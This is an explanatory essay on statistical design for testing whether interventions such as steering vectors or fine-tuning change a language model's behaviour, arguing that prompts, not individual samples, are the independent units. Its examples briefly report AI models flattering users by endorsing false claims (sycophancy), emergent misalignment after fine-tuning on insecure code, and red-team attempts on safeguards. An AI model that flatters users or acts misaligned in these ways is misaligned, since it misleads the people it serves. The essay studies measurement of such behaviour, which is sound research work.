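# Testing whether an intervention changes a language model's behaviour: statistical design with prompts as clusters

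## What is tested when a language model is changed

A language model is a program that reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Researchers often change a model to make it, for example, refuse dangerous requests or stop flattering its users, and then want to know whether its behaviour changed. They usually collect many answers from both the changed model and the original, all to one limited list of prompts. Interpreting those answers is a problem in experimental statistics, and most of the tools for it are decades old. Language models are peculiar in that a researcher can easily generate a thousand new answers to one prompt. Those answers provide very little information about how the model responds to other prompts, so the prompt, not the answer, is normally the unit of evidence.

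### Interventions and arms

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model, or to the fixed text that accompanies every prompt, whose effect on behaviour someone wants to measure. Four kinds are common:

- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes).
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, which shifts its weights, the stored numbers that training produced.
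- Weight editing overwrites chosen weights directly, with no training.
- A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of the user's message. The weights stay as they were.

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical steering method. It starts with 100 questions in which a user states a false belief, each paired with two prewritten answers, one endorsing the belief and one correcting it. The model processes both answers, and the average difference between their activations at layer 20 becomes the steering vector. The researchers add a positive multiple of this vector to push the model towards endorsing false beliefs, and a negative multiple to see whether the same vector can suppress this behaviour.

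*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares weight editing with fine-tuning, using the same 16 examples of a task for both. The editor may overwrite any of the 494 million parameters of the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the test harness rejects code that runs an optimiser. The fine-tuning baselines train anywhere from about 5,800 parameters to all of them.

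These differences hardly matter for the statistics. AxBench, one of the benchmarks that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reviews, evaluates steering, prompting and fine-tuning in the same way, with 500 targets. In each case, two versions of the model answer the same prompts, and these versions are the two arms of the experiment. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats the claim that a manipulation altered a model's behaviour as a causal claim. Such a claim is in doubt if anything besides the intervention differed between the arms. *HeadEdit* (2026), which compares several ways of steering, therefore uses the same evaluation prompts, generation settings and judges for all of them.

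### From an answer to a score

A sample is one answer that one arm gives to one prompt. Each sample needs a score. If the question is whether a model agrees with a false claim, the natural score is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, so the mean score is the agreement rate. The score comes from either a fixed rule or a second language model, called the judge. Rules are more common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 81.3% of 445 benchmark papers used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used a judge model.

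A rule works well when the prompt requires a short verdict. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told the model to answer YES or NO and then explain. A parser looked for the verdict at the start of the answer, then in the first three sentences, and then looked for set phrases of agreement or disagreement. The parser matched human judgement on 95 to 96% of 100 pattern-matched answers.

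Free answers are harder. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two small models on trivia questions that the models had answered correctly, and counted how often they gave in. A rule that searches for the text of the correct answer goes wrong on "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", because the word Mars is still there. That rule understated giving in by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other, measured against a judge model. (The judge had an accident of its own. The program that read its verdicts looked for the string CORRECT first, found it inside INCORRECT, and recorded 190 correct answers and no wrong ones before the researchers noticed that the tally was impossible.)

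Judge models also have systematic biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own output. An intervention that only makes answers longer could therefore change the scores without affecting the behaviour being tested.

### Why two runs on one prompt differ

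A language model given the same prompt twice will often produce different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most probable piece. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation, including hardware that does not compute identically every time, randomness in the environment, and the evaluation procedure itself. Two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the gap that a paper reports between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons.

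Drawing several samples per prompt and averaging them is a better way to handle the randomness in a model's outputs than fixing the seed of the random number generator or lowering the temperature. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the latter two methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model, and an intervention produces a different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model behaviour that the researcher set out to study.

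### The quantity of interest

Write $p_i$ for the unmodified model's probability of agreeing on prompt $i$, and $q_i$ for the modified model's. The true effect of the intervention on that prompt is $\delta_i = q_i - p_i$. Nobody observes $\delta_i$ directly. What the researcher can compute is the prompt-level difference $d_i$, which is the modified arm's mean score over its $K$ samples minus the unmodified arm's mean over its own $K$. The quantity of interest is the average of the true effects over a population of prompts:

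$$\delta = \mathrm{E}[\delta_i].$$

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions, and makes that population the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, adopts the same distinction between the listed questions and the population. In *New Report*, NIST's announcement, benchmark accuracy is performance on the listed questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of questions they resemble. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang allows that sometimes only the list matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public. This is rarely the case in studies of interventions, because hardly anyone steers a model to change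 its answers to a hundred particular prompts.

$\delta$ is an average, so it depends on which prompts are included. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work that steering effects can vary substantially across concepts, prompt templates and datasets, and *SteerCheck* (2026) describes steering vectors as brittle when prompts shift. In Buchan's experiment, the vector cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had previously agreed with both a view and its opposite (cats are better than dogs, dogs are better than cats), but by only 14% on correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement started above 90% in both groups. The average over a list containing both kinds of prompt would depend mostly on their proportions. The variance of $\delta_i$ across the population, called the effect variance and written $\tau^2$,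 measures how much the effect differs between prompts.

### Two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a statement of no effect that a test is meant to refute. For an intervention, "no effect" can mean two things. Under the average null, $\delta = 0$, so the mean score over the population of prompts does not change. Under the sharp null, which is much stronger, the intervention does not change the distribution of answers to any prompt.

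In a population of two equally common prompts, an intervention might raise agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 on one prompt and lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 on the other. The effects, +0.2 and −0.2, average to zero, so the average null is true even though the sharp null is false. If the sharp null is true, the average null must also be true, because the average cannot change when no distribution changes on any prompt.

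Aamir and Bin Adil's data contain a close example of this, although they varied the user's message and not the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave in on 60 of 159 questions when the user claimed to be an expert, and on the same number when the user claimed to be upset. But on 26 questions it gave in only to the expert, and on another 26 only to the upset user. The researchers had the model always write the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling does not explain these differences. The observed average difference is exactly zero, even though about a third of the questions changed outcome.

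Which null to test depends on the claim. To claim that a model now agrees less often with false claims, a researcher needs to reject the average null in the direction of less agreement. Rejecting the sharp null supports only the weaker claim that the intervention had some effect on at least one prompt. The sharp null also covers every aspect of the answer, not just agreement. An intervention that made answers ruder without changing any agreement rate would violate it, but no test on agreement scores could detect that violation.

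### Errors, error bars and p-values

A test's false-positive rate is how often it would reject the null hypothesis over many repetitions of an experiment in which the null is true. By convention, researchers aim to keep this rate at 5%. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null when an effect of a stated size exists, so a test with a power of 0.8 misses an effect of that size in about one experiment in five.

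The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment with fresh prompts and fresh samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of such repetitions. With many prompts, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null is true. If the researcher rejects the null whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05, the false-positive rate is 5%, provided that the standard error is correct.

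Miller gives a fictional comparison of two models. On a set of coding problems, the first model scores 3.1 percentage points below the second, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95% interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0, which includes zero, and the p-value is about 0.14. On a much larger set of mathematics problems, the first model scores 2.5 points above the second, with a standard error of 0.7. This difference is smaller but better established, because its 95% interval, from +1.2 to +3.8, excludes zero.

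*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post by Arawjo, points out that error bars on a chart that extend one standard error to either side capture the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume they almost always do.

None of these guarantees holds when the scorer is systematically biased. Arawjo's simulations found too many false positives when researchers ran tests directly on judge scores, and for many measures of agreement between judge and humans, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". He recommends having people score a small subset, using their scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the analysis for it.

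### The running example

The numbers from here on come from an invented experiment. A steering intervention is meant to make a model agree less often with users' false claims, and an answer scores 1 if the model agrees. The intervention lowers the true agreement rate in the population of prompts from 0.30 to 0.22, so $\delta = -0.08$. Of the researcher's 300 prompts, 79 are for tuning the intervention, 99 for calibrating a later check and 122 for the test itself. The model answers each prompt $K = 10$ times in each of the two arms, giving 2,440 answers on the test prompts alone.

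| Parameter | Unmodified arm | Modified arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement rate | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Variance of the true rate between prompts | 0.06 | 0.0216 |
| Mean variance of scores within a prompt | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect variance is $\tau^2 = 0.04$.

The variance between prompts reflects how much the model's rate of agreement differs from one false claim to another. Its square root in the unmodified arm is about 0.24, on a mean of 0.30, so the model almost never agrees with some claims and usually agrees with others. The variance within a prompt comes from random sampling. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total variance in the unmodified arm is $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$, the sum of 0.06 between prompts and 0.15 within them. In the modified arm, the total is $0.22 \times 0.78 = 0.1716$, the sum of 0.0216 between prompts and 0.15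 within them.

An effect variance of 0.04 means a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average effect of −0.08. If the effects followed a bell curve, steering would raise agreement on about a third of the prompts. The figures also imply a correlation of about 0.58 between the two arms' true rates, so claims the model agreed with more often before steering tend to be the ones it agrees with more often afterwards.

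### How often evaluations report any test

Published evaluations seldom include this kind of analysis. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark. Expert reviewers coded each one. Only 16.0%, about 71 papers, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. The share that used a statistical test may be lower, because uncertainty estimates alone were enough for a paper to be counted.

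The count covers new benchmarks, not studies of interventions, and it leaves out what companies release without peer review. It means that many comparisons lack the analysis needed for a strong claim, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that it does not mean the differences in the other papers are all noise. Arawjo's informal account is that error bars have since become more common in AI companies' own charts, but almost all the ones he saw showed standard errors, often without a label. The only report he found that plotted 95% confidence intervals came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

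## Why prompts, not samples, are the independent units

The argument for counting prompts has three premises:

1. The claim is about prompts in general, including ones the researcher never tried.
2. The prompts in the experiment are independent draws from that population, or the researcher can reasonably treat them that way.
3. Samples from one prompt share its topic, wording and difficulty, so their scores resemble one another.

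If all of this holds, another sample from a prompt makes the researcher surer about that prompt and adds nothing about the others.

Suppose the researcher in the running example uses only one prompt, in which the user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and draws 10,000 answers from each arm. The standard error of the difference on this prompt is about 0.005, so the researcher knows the effect on it to within about one percentage point. But this effect is only one draw from a widely spread population of effects. Under the bell curve assumed earlier, steering raises agreement on about a third of prompts, and the researcher could easily have picked one of those.

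Now suppose the average effect were zero, with the same spread across prompts. A test that treated the 20,000 answers as independent would give a significant result for about 96% of the prompts the researcher might have picked, against an intended false-positive rate of 5%. Nearly all of those changes would be real for the prompt tested, but they would be poor evidence about the average. If the researcher divided the 20,000 answers among 10,000 prompts, with one answer per arm for each prompt, the standard error for the population average would be about 0.006, compared with about 0.2 for the single prompt.

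Samples from the same prompt are dependent because they share an agreement rate that the researcher does not know, so each answer gives information about the others. If the rate were known, the samples would be independent, since the software makes a fresh random draw each time. In the unmodified arm of the running example, a sample from a randomly chosen prompt has a 30% chance of agreeing. If it agrees, the chance that a second sample from the same prompt agrees rises to 50%, while the chance for a sample from a different prompt stays at 30%.

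The ecologist Hurlbert gave the name "sacrificial pseudoreplication" to the mistake of pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate units. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the same term. Miller warns against the language-model version of this mistake, which is computing a single standard error over all $K \times N$ answers, and recommends averaging each question's answers first. Lin wants researchers to define the unit of analysis when they design the experiment.

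### If only the listed prompts matter

The argument fails when the claim is only about the prompts on the list. A company might offer its customers 50 questions as buttons, with no way to type anything else. Those 50 questions are then the whole population, and the only uncertainty comes from the sampling of answers, which are independent given the prompt. It is correct to treat the prompts as fixed, and 1,000 answers per button would settle the matter almost completely. (Even then the researcher should measure how answers scatter around their own prompt's mean, not around the overall mean as a simple pooled calculation does.)

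In the running example, each arm has a sampling variance of 0.15 per response. With ten samples per prompt in each arm, sampling noise adds (0.15 + 0.15) / 10 = 0.03 to the variance of each prompt-level difference. A fixed-prompt analysis includes only this noise, which gives the average difference over the 122 test prompts a standard error of about 0.016. An analysis that treats the prompts as a sample also includes the effect variance of 0.04, which raises the standard error to about 0.024. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces the sampling noise but not the effect variance.

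Both standard errors are correct, but they apply to different claims. The researcher can use 0.016 when reporting how much steering reduced agreement with these 122 false claims, but needs 0.024 to conclude that steering reduces agreement with false claims in general.

### An older dispute about words

Psychologists who study language had this argument half a century ago. A typical experiment timed people as they read two kinds of word, say nouns and verbs. The researchers averaged each person's times over the words and tested whether the difference between nouns and verbs held across people. A test like that shows that new people would probably respond in the same way to the same words. In 1973 Herbert Clark objected that the published conclusions were about nouns and verbs in general, of which the experiment contained only a small selection. He called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect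 fallacy. His remedy combined two test statistics, $F_1$, computed across people, and $F_2$, computed across words:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

This is smaller than either statistic alone, so an effect has to be consistent across both people and words to reach significance.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, using $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's remedy, min F′, was very conservative when words varied little or when the treatment affected everyone similarly.

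In the best-known reply, *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers (1999) agreed that Clark's critique had profoundly changed how psychologists analysed their data, but thought that misconceptions about it had become common. Differences between words distort a comparison when each condition has its own words. If the experimenter matches the words carefully, or rotates them so that every word appears in every condition, most of the distortion disappears and the test across people is enough.

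That reply justifies the pooled analysis of an intervention only to the extent that the effect's variance across prompts is near zero, which the researcher rarely knows in advance. Both arms usually answer the same prompts, so a false claim that the model readily accepts raises the scores of both, and much of that increase cancels in the difference. Differences in the effect itself do not cancel, however, so the average effect still depends on which false claims the researcher included.

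Treating prompts as the independent units also has fewer drawbacks here than the equivalent precaution had in psychology. With one model and one set of prompts, there is no sample of human subjects to account for alongside the prompts, so min F′ is unnecessary. If steering had the same effect on every prompt, the prompt-level differences would vary only through sampling noise, and the standard error computed from them would be correspondingly smaller.

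For experiments that sample two things at once, such as people and words, multilevel models are a more modern option than Clark's formula. They estimate the variation between people and between words together. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen argues for using them instead of separate tests for people and words.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

The objection to the second premise is harder to answer. Researchers write their prompts, collect them from older benchmarks, or have a language model generate them, rather than sampling them at random from a population that anyone could list.

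*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. It used 350 prompts in seven categories. Keough assembled ten examples per category and had Claude 4.5 Opus write the rest. He notes that real users' prompts vary more in phrasing, context and intent. The prompts may also be less independent, since a model that writes dozens of variations on ten examples may well produce near-duplicates.

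Test prompts can differ greatly from real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two standard collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers write.

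A defender of Miller's approach could say that it doesn't require prompts to be drawn at random from a real population, because his population of questions is explicitly hypothetical. A researcher can define it as the prompts that the same procedure would have produced on another day. The standard error across prompts then measures how much the result depends on which prompts the procedure happened to produce. It does not measure how those prompts differ from the ones real users write, so the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about real users.

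The objection is a good reason to state claims modestly, but it doesn't justify treating samples as the independent units, because a thousand more answers to a handwritten prompt don't make the prompt more representative. Someone who rejects the hypothetical population altogether should use the fixed-prompt analysis and limit the conclusion to the prompts tested.

### Clusters larger than a prompt

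Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a single prompt. To identify it, a researcher can imagine repeating the whole experiment with new material. Items that they would replace together belong to the same cluster.

Ten wordings of the Great Wall claim are ten prompts, but they form one cluster if the researcher wants to generalise to other false claims. This is because the researcher would sample by drawing a new claim and then writing ten wordings of it. Paraphrases are still useful because they average out the quirks of any one wording.

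A researcher might fill the blank in the template "My doctor told me that ___. Is that right?" with 50 different false statements. The 50 statements can serve as independent units for a claim about this template. For a claim about how the model treats false statements however users phrase them, the researcher has tried only one phrasing, and 500 more statements would not change that. Phrasing can matter a good deal. Didenko and colleagues cite earlier work with 100 templates for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which the best and worst templates differed by about 10% on average within a subject, although the rankings of models, averaged over subjects, hardly changed.

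Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and questions about a difficult passage are likely to be difficult too. Translating one arithmetic problem into ten languages produces ten questions with the same arithmetic. Miller measured how these groupings affect the standard error of a model's average score, using Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The standard errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

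| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective sample size. DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones, MGSM's 2,500 as about 700, and RACE-H's 3,498 as about 2,900. RACE-H loses less than DROP at least partly because it has only three or four questions per passage, compared with DROP's sixteen. These ratios apply to one model's score. They can be quite different for a difference between two arms, because some of what the questions in a cluster share cancels out.

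Miller describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale. If the scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the result matches the naive calculation. A researcher who clusters by passage therefore uses the data to estimate how much questions on a passage resemble one another, and doesn't have to assume that they do.

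Didenko and colleagues treat translations similarly. Their items are vignettes, short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, and a model's score is how often it chooses one side. Eleven of their twenty models answered the vignettes in Russian as well as English. Because the vignette is their unit of analysis, the Russian version is a second measurement of the same item and does not increase the number of items.

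An expert trying to break a model's safeguards may send a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the previous reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent or identically distributed. A second trial starts from the beginning, with another operator or random seed, and carries nothing over from the first.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero the model always writes its most probable next piece of text, so in principle all samples from a prompt are identical, and ten of them should count as one observation. In practice there are small differences. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. After the engineers changed the software so that a request's result no longer depended on what else the hardware was processing, all 1,000 answers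 were identical.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but it doesn't make the prompts more alike and can make them less alike, as a calculation by Miller shows. Suppose that questions have true/false answers and that the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature one is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of this chance between questions is 1/12, and the sampling noise of a single answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is the same as with one sample at temperature one, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated sampling can't reduce it.

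### Steering methods tested on many concepts

Some studies test whether a steering method works in general, rather than whether one vector changes one behaviour. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that can steer a model towards any concept described in words, such as "numerical references or identifiers". They held out 500 concepts from training and drew 100 of those at random for evaluation. Each concept came with ten instructions, giving 1,000 answers for each version of the method. A judge model rated the answers, and the combined score ran from 0 to 2.

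Jin and colleagues average the ten scores for each concept and base their standard errors on the 100 averages. I think they choose the right unit for the wrong reason. They report that scores within a concept have a standard deviation of 0.427, against 0.241 for the concept averages, and take this to confirm that the concept is the right unit. But large variation within concepts, relative to the variation between them, weakens the case for using concepts as the unit. Pooling the 1,000 answers would be harmless if the concepts did not differ at all, and is most harmful when concepts differ a lot and answers within a concept hardly vary.

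Some of the 0.241 is noise, because each concept's average comes from only ten scattered scores. If the instructions are independent within each concept, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.135, and removing it leaves about 0.20 for real differences between concepts. The intraclass correlation is then about 0.18. Even this modest correlation matters, because treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.016, compared with 0.024 from the concept averages.

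The sampling scheme determines the independent unit. Jin and colleagues drew concepts at random and make a claim about concepts the network has never encountered, so the concept is the unit whatever the two standard deviations are. The variances only determine how much error the wrong choice would cause. Didenko and colleagues cite a general result by Abadie and colleagues that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not enough to establish it.

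Clark's problem can also arise with the instructions. If the same ten are used for all 100 concepts, averaging by concept accounts for the choice of concepts but treats the instructions as fixed, so the result might not hold for other instructions. A multilevel model of the kind Baayen recommends would have to include both concepts and instructions. Models can be the sampled units too. Didenko and colleagues point out that rankings of language models need to treat each model as a cluster, and that with panels of 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test can have a false-positive rate of 8 to 12%.

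The running example uses one steering vector and one behaviour, and only the false claims vary. The prompt remains the independent unit if each prompt contains a different claim.

### What happens when researchers count prompts

In Keough's sycophancy audit, eight versions of Gemini answered the 350 prompts under three conditions: no safety instruction, a short one and an elaborate one. With some repeats, this produced 8,830 responses, which the main tests treated as independent. Keough then measured an intraclass correlation of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt, which meant that the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. He concludes that his confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

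The correlated answers came from different models under different instructions, so the correlation reflects something about the prompts that persists across models. The factor of 2.3 is appropriate for an average score, but not necessarily for comparisons in which the same prompts appear on both sides. Keough retested the difference between generations of Gemini with the prompt as the unit, and it was still highly significant, with a p-value of about $10^{-53}$. Using the wrong unit had exaggerated the precision but had not produced the finding. An effect closer to the significance threshold might not have remained significant.

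Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treated the prompt cluster as the independent unit from the start. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated questions. One fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 generations across three random seeds and 83 prompt clusters. The model answered eight of the questions 50 times per seed, which produced 1,200 of the 2,100 generations.

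Treating the generations as independent would give a 95% interval of about 27.7% ± 1.9 points. Nadaf's interval is more than three times as wide, from 21.3% to 34.6%. His intervention, which blocked a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, reduced the rate to zero on all 83 clusters, a convincing result whether the unit is the generation or the prompt. The choice of unit matters more for a subtler comparison in the same paper. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of training on insecure code pushes the model towards misaligned answers, and compared this with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The push was greater for the insecure version on 69% of 75 prompt clusters, a figure readers can interpret directly as a statement about prompts.

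### Four flagged prompts out of 328

The meaning of a published number can also depend on whether it counts prompts or samples. Kaur discusses an older example, the model card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and limits) for Anthropic's Claude 2. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that on four prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal.

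With the prompt as the unit, this is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If a prompt counted as flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur reports that about half the responses to one of the four prompts went wrong, so dividing 4 by 1,640 would understate the rate.

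On that same reading, the share of flagged prompts depends on how many times the company sampled each one. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of being flagged in five samples and about a 39% chance in fifty. More sampling would have raised the headline figure with no change in the model. Kaur proposes an easy remedy, which is to publish the unit of analysis with either the correlation within prompts or the effective number of observations.

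## How much noise prompts and samples each add

The measured difference between two arms depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use and which answers the model happened to give. Each adds variance, the two variances sum, and a few short formulas give the size of each. The same formulas show when a test that treats every answer as independent understates the uncertainty and when it overstates it.

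### The mean score of one arm

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe a benchmark run as two random draws. The first draw picks a prompt, which determines the model's probability $p_i$ of scoring 1 on that prompt. The second draw produces $K$ answers, each of which scores 1 with probability $p_i$. Let $B$ be the variance of $p_i$ between prompts and $W$ the average variance of scores within a prompt.

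The mean score on prompt $i$ equals $p_i$ plus a sampling error. Averaging $K$ independent answers divides their variance by $K$, so the error has an average variance of $W/K$. The error is uncorrelated with $p_i$, so the two variances add, and the mean scores of different prompts have variance $B + W/K$. Averaging over $N$ independent prompts divides everything by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{B + W/K}{N}.$$

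In the unmodified arm of the running example, $B = 0.06$ and $W = 0.15$. With 122 prompts and ten samples each, the variance is $(B + W/10)/122 = 0.075/122$, which gives a standard error of about 0.025. Adding prompts reduces the contributions of both $B$ and $W$, but adding samples per prompt reduces only the contribution of $W$.

Miller's true/false example from the previous section has $B = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$ at temperature one. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. He advises raising $K$ until $W/K$ is much smaller than $B$, after which further answers are nearly useless.

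### What ten samples are worth

A researcher who ignores the clustering would treat the $NK$ answers as independent and compute a variance of $(B + W)/(NK)$. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives the design effect:

$$\frac{(B + W/K)/N}{(B + W)/(NK)} = \frac{KB + W}{B + W} = 1 + (K-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{B+W}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the ratio to survey research by Kish, who in 1965 needed to account for surveys often interviewing several people from one neighbourhood.

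For the unmodified arm, $\rho$ is 0.06/0.21, or 0.286, and the design effect at $K = 10$ is 3.57, so the 1,220 answers give about as much precision as 342 independent ones. The modified arm has a correlation of 0.126 and a design effect of 2.13, because steering has made its agreement rates more alike across prompts. Kaur cautions that using a number like 342 in a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes is only a first approximation, since the design effect corrects the variance and not the whole distribution.

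As $K$ grows, the effective number of independent answers per prompt approaches $1/\rho$, which is 3.5 in this arm. The 122 prompts together are therefore equivalent to no more than 427 independent answers, however many times each is sampled. The limit is often lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models classified the same items ten times each. The correlation between repeated ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

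*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variance on programming problems. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews, five times under each of two prompt templates, and the site's own judge passed or failed every program. Over the 14 models that ran under comparable settings, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. It was this high because models passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% compared with running each problem once.

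Zhou and colleagues also show that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about these 99 problems only, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts the stable differences in difficulty as random noise. With intervals that accounted for the clustering, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking were too close to separate.

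These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues say that repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. Questions about false claims may well give different results from programming problems, so a researcher should measure $B$ and $W$ on the kind of prompts the study will use.

Estimating $B$ and $W$ separately takes at least two samples per prompt, because a single wrong answer could come from a prompt the model always gets wrong or from one it gets wrong only sometimes. The variance of answers around their own prompt's mean, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$ because that mean is itself estimated, gives $W$. The variance of the prompt means estimates $B + W/K$, so subtracting $W/K$ gives $B$. Zhang and colleagues use the raw variance of the prompt means where their formula calls for $B$, then add the sampling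 term, which counts part of the sampling noise twice. This hardly matters at their 50 samples per prompt, but with ten it would make the standard error in the running example about 9% too large.

### The same prompts in both arms

The prompt-level difference $d_i$ is the true effect $\delta_i$ plus the sampling error of the modified arm minus that of the unmodified arm. The true effects have variance $\tau^2$, and the two errors have average variances $W_1/K$ and $W_0/K$, with subscript 1 for the modified arm and 0 for the unmodified one. Since the three parts are uncorrelated,

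$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\tau^2 + (W_0 + W_1)/K}{N}.$$

Miller gives the same formula, except that he writes $\omega^2$ for the effect variance and lets the two arms have different numbers of samples.

The between-prompt variances $B_0$ and $B_1$ enter the formula only through the effect variance, $\tau^2 = B_0 + B_1 - 2C$, where $C$ is the covariance between the two arms' true rates. This is because difficulty that a prompt has in both arms cancels in the difference. If each arm used its own set of $N$ prompts, nothing would cancel, and $B_0 + B_1$ would replace $\tau^2$. In the running example, 0.0816 would replace 0.04. With 122 prompts in each arm, the standard errors of the difference are as follows.

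| Design or analysis | K = 1 | K = 10 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts in both arms | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Different prompts in each arm | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| All samples treated as independent | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0 |

The second design is worse even though it uses 244 prompts. Even with unlimited samples, its standard error is larger than that of the paired design with eight samples per prompt. The last row comes from analysing the paired data incorrectly, and at $K = 10$ its standard error is slightly below the smallest that any number of samples could achieve.

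Repeated sampling improves the precision of the paired difference more than that of a single score. Going from one sample per prompt to an unlimited number divides the variance of the unmodified arm's mean by 3.5 and the variance of the paired difference by 8.5. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but none of the sampling noise, so sampling noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

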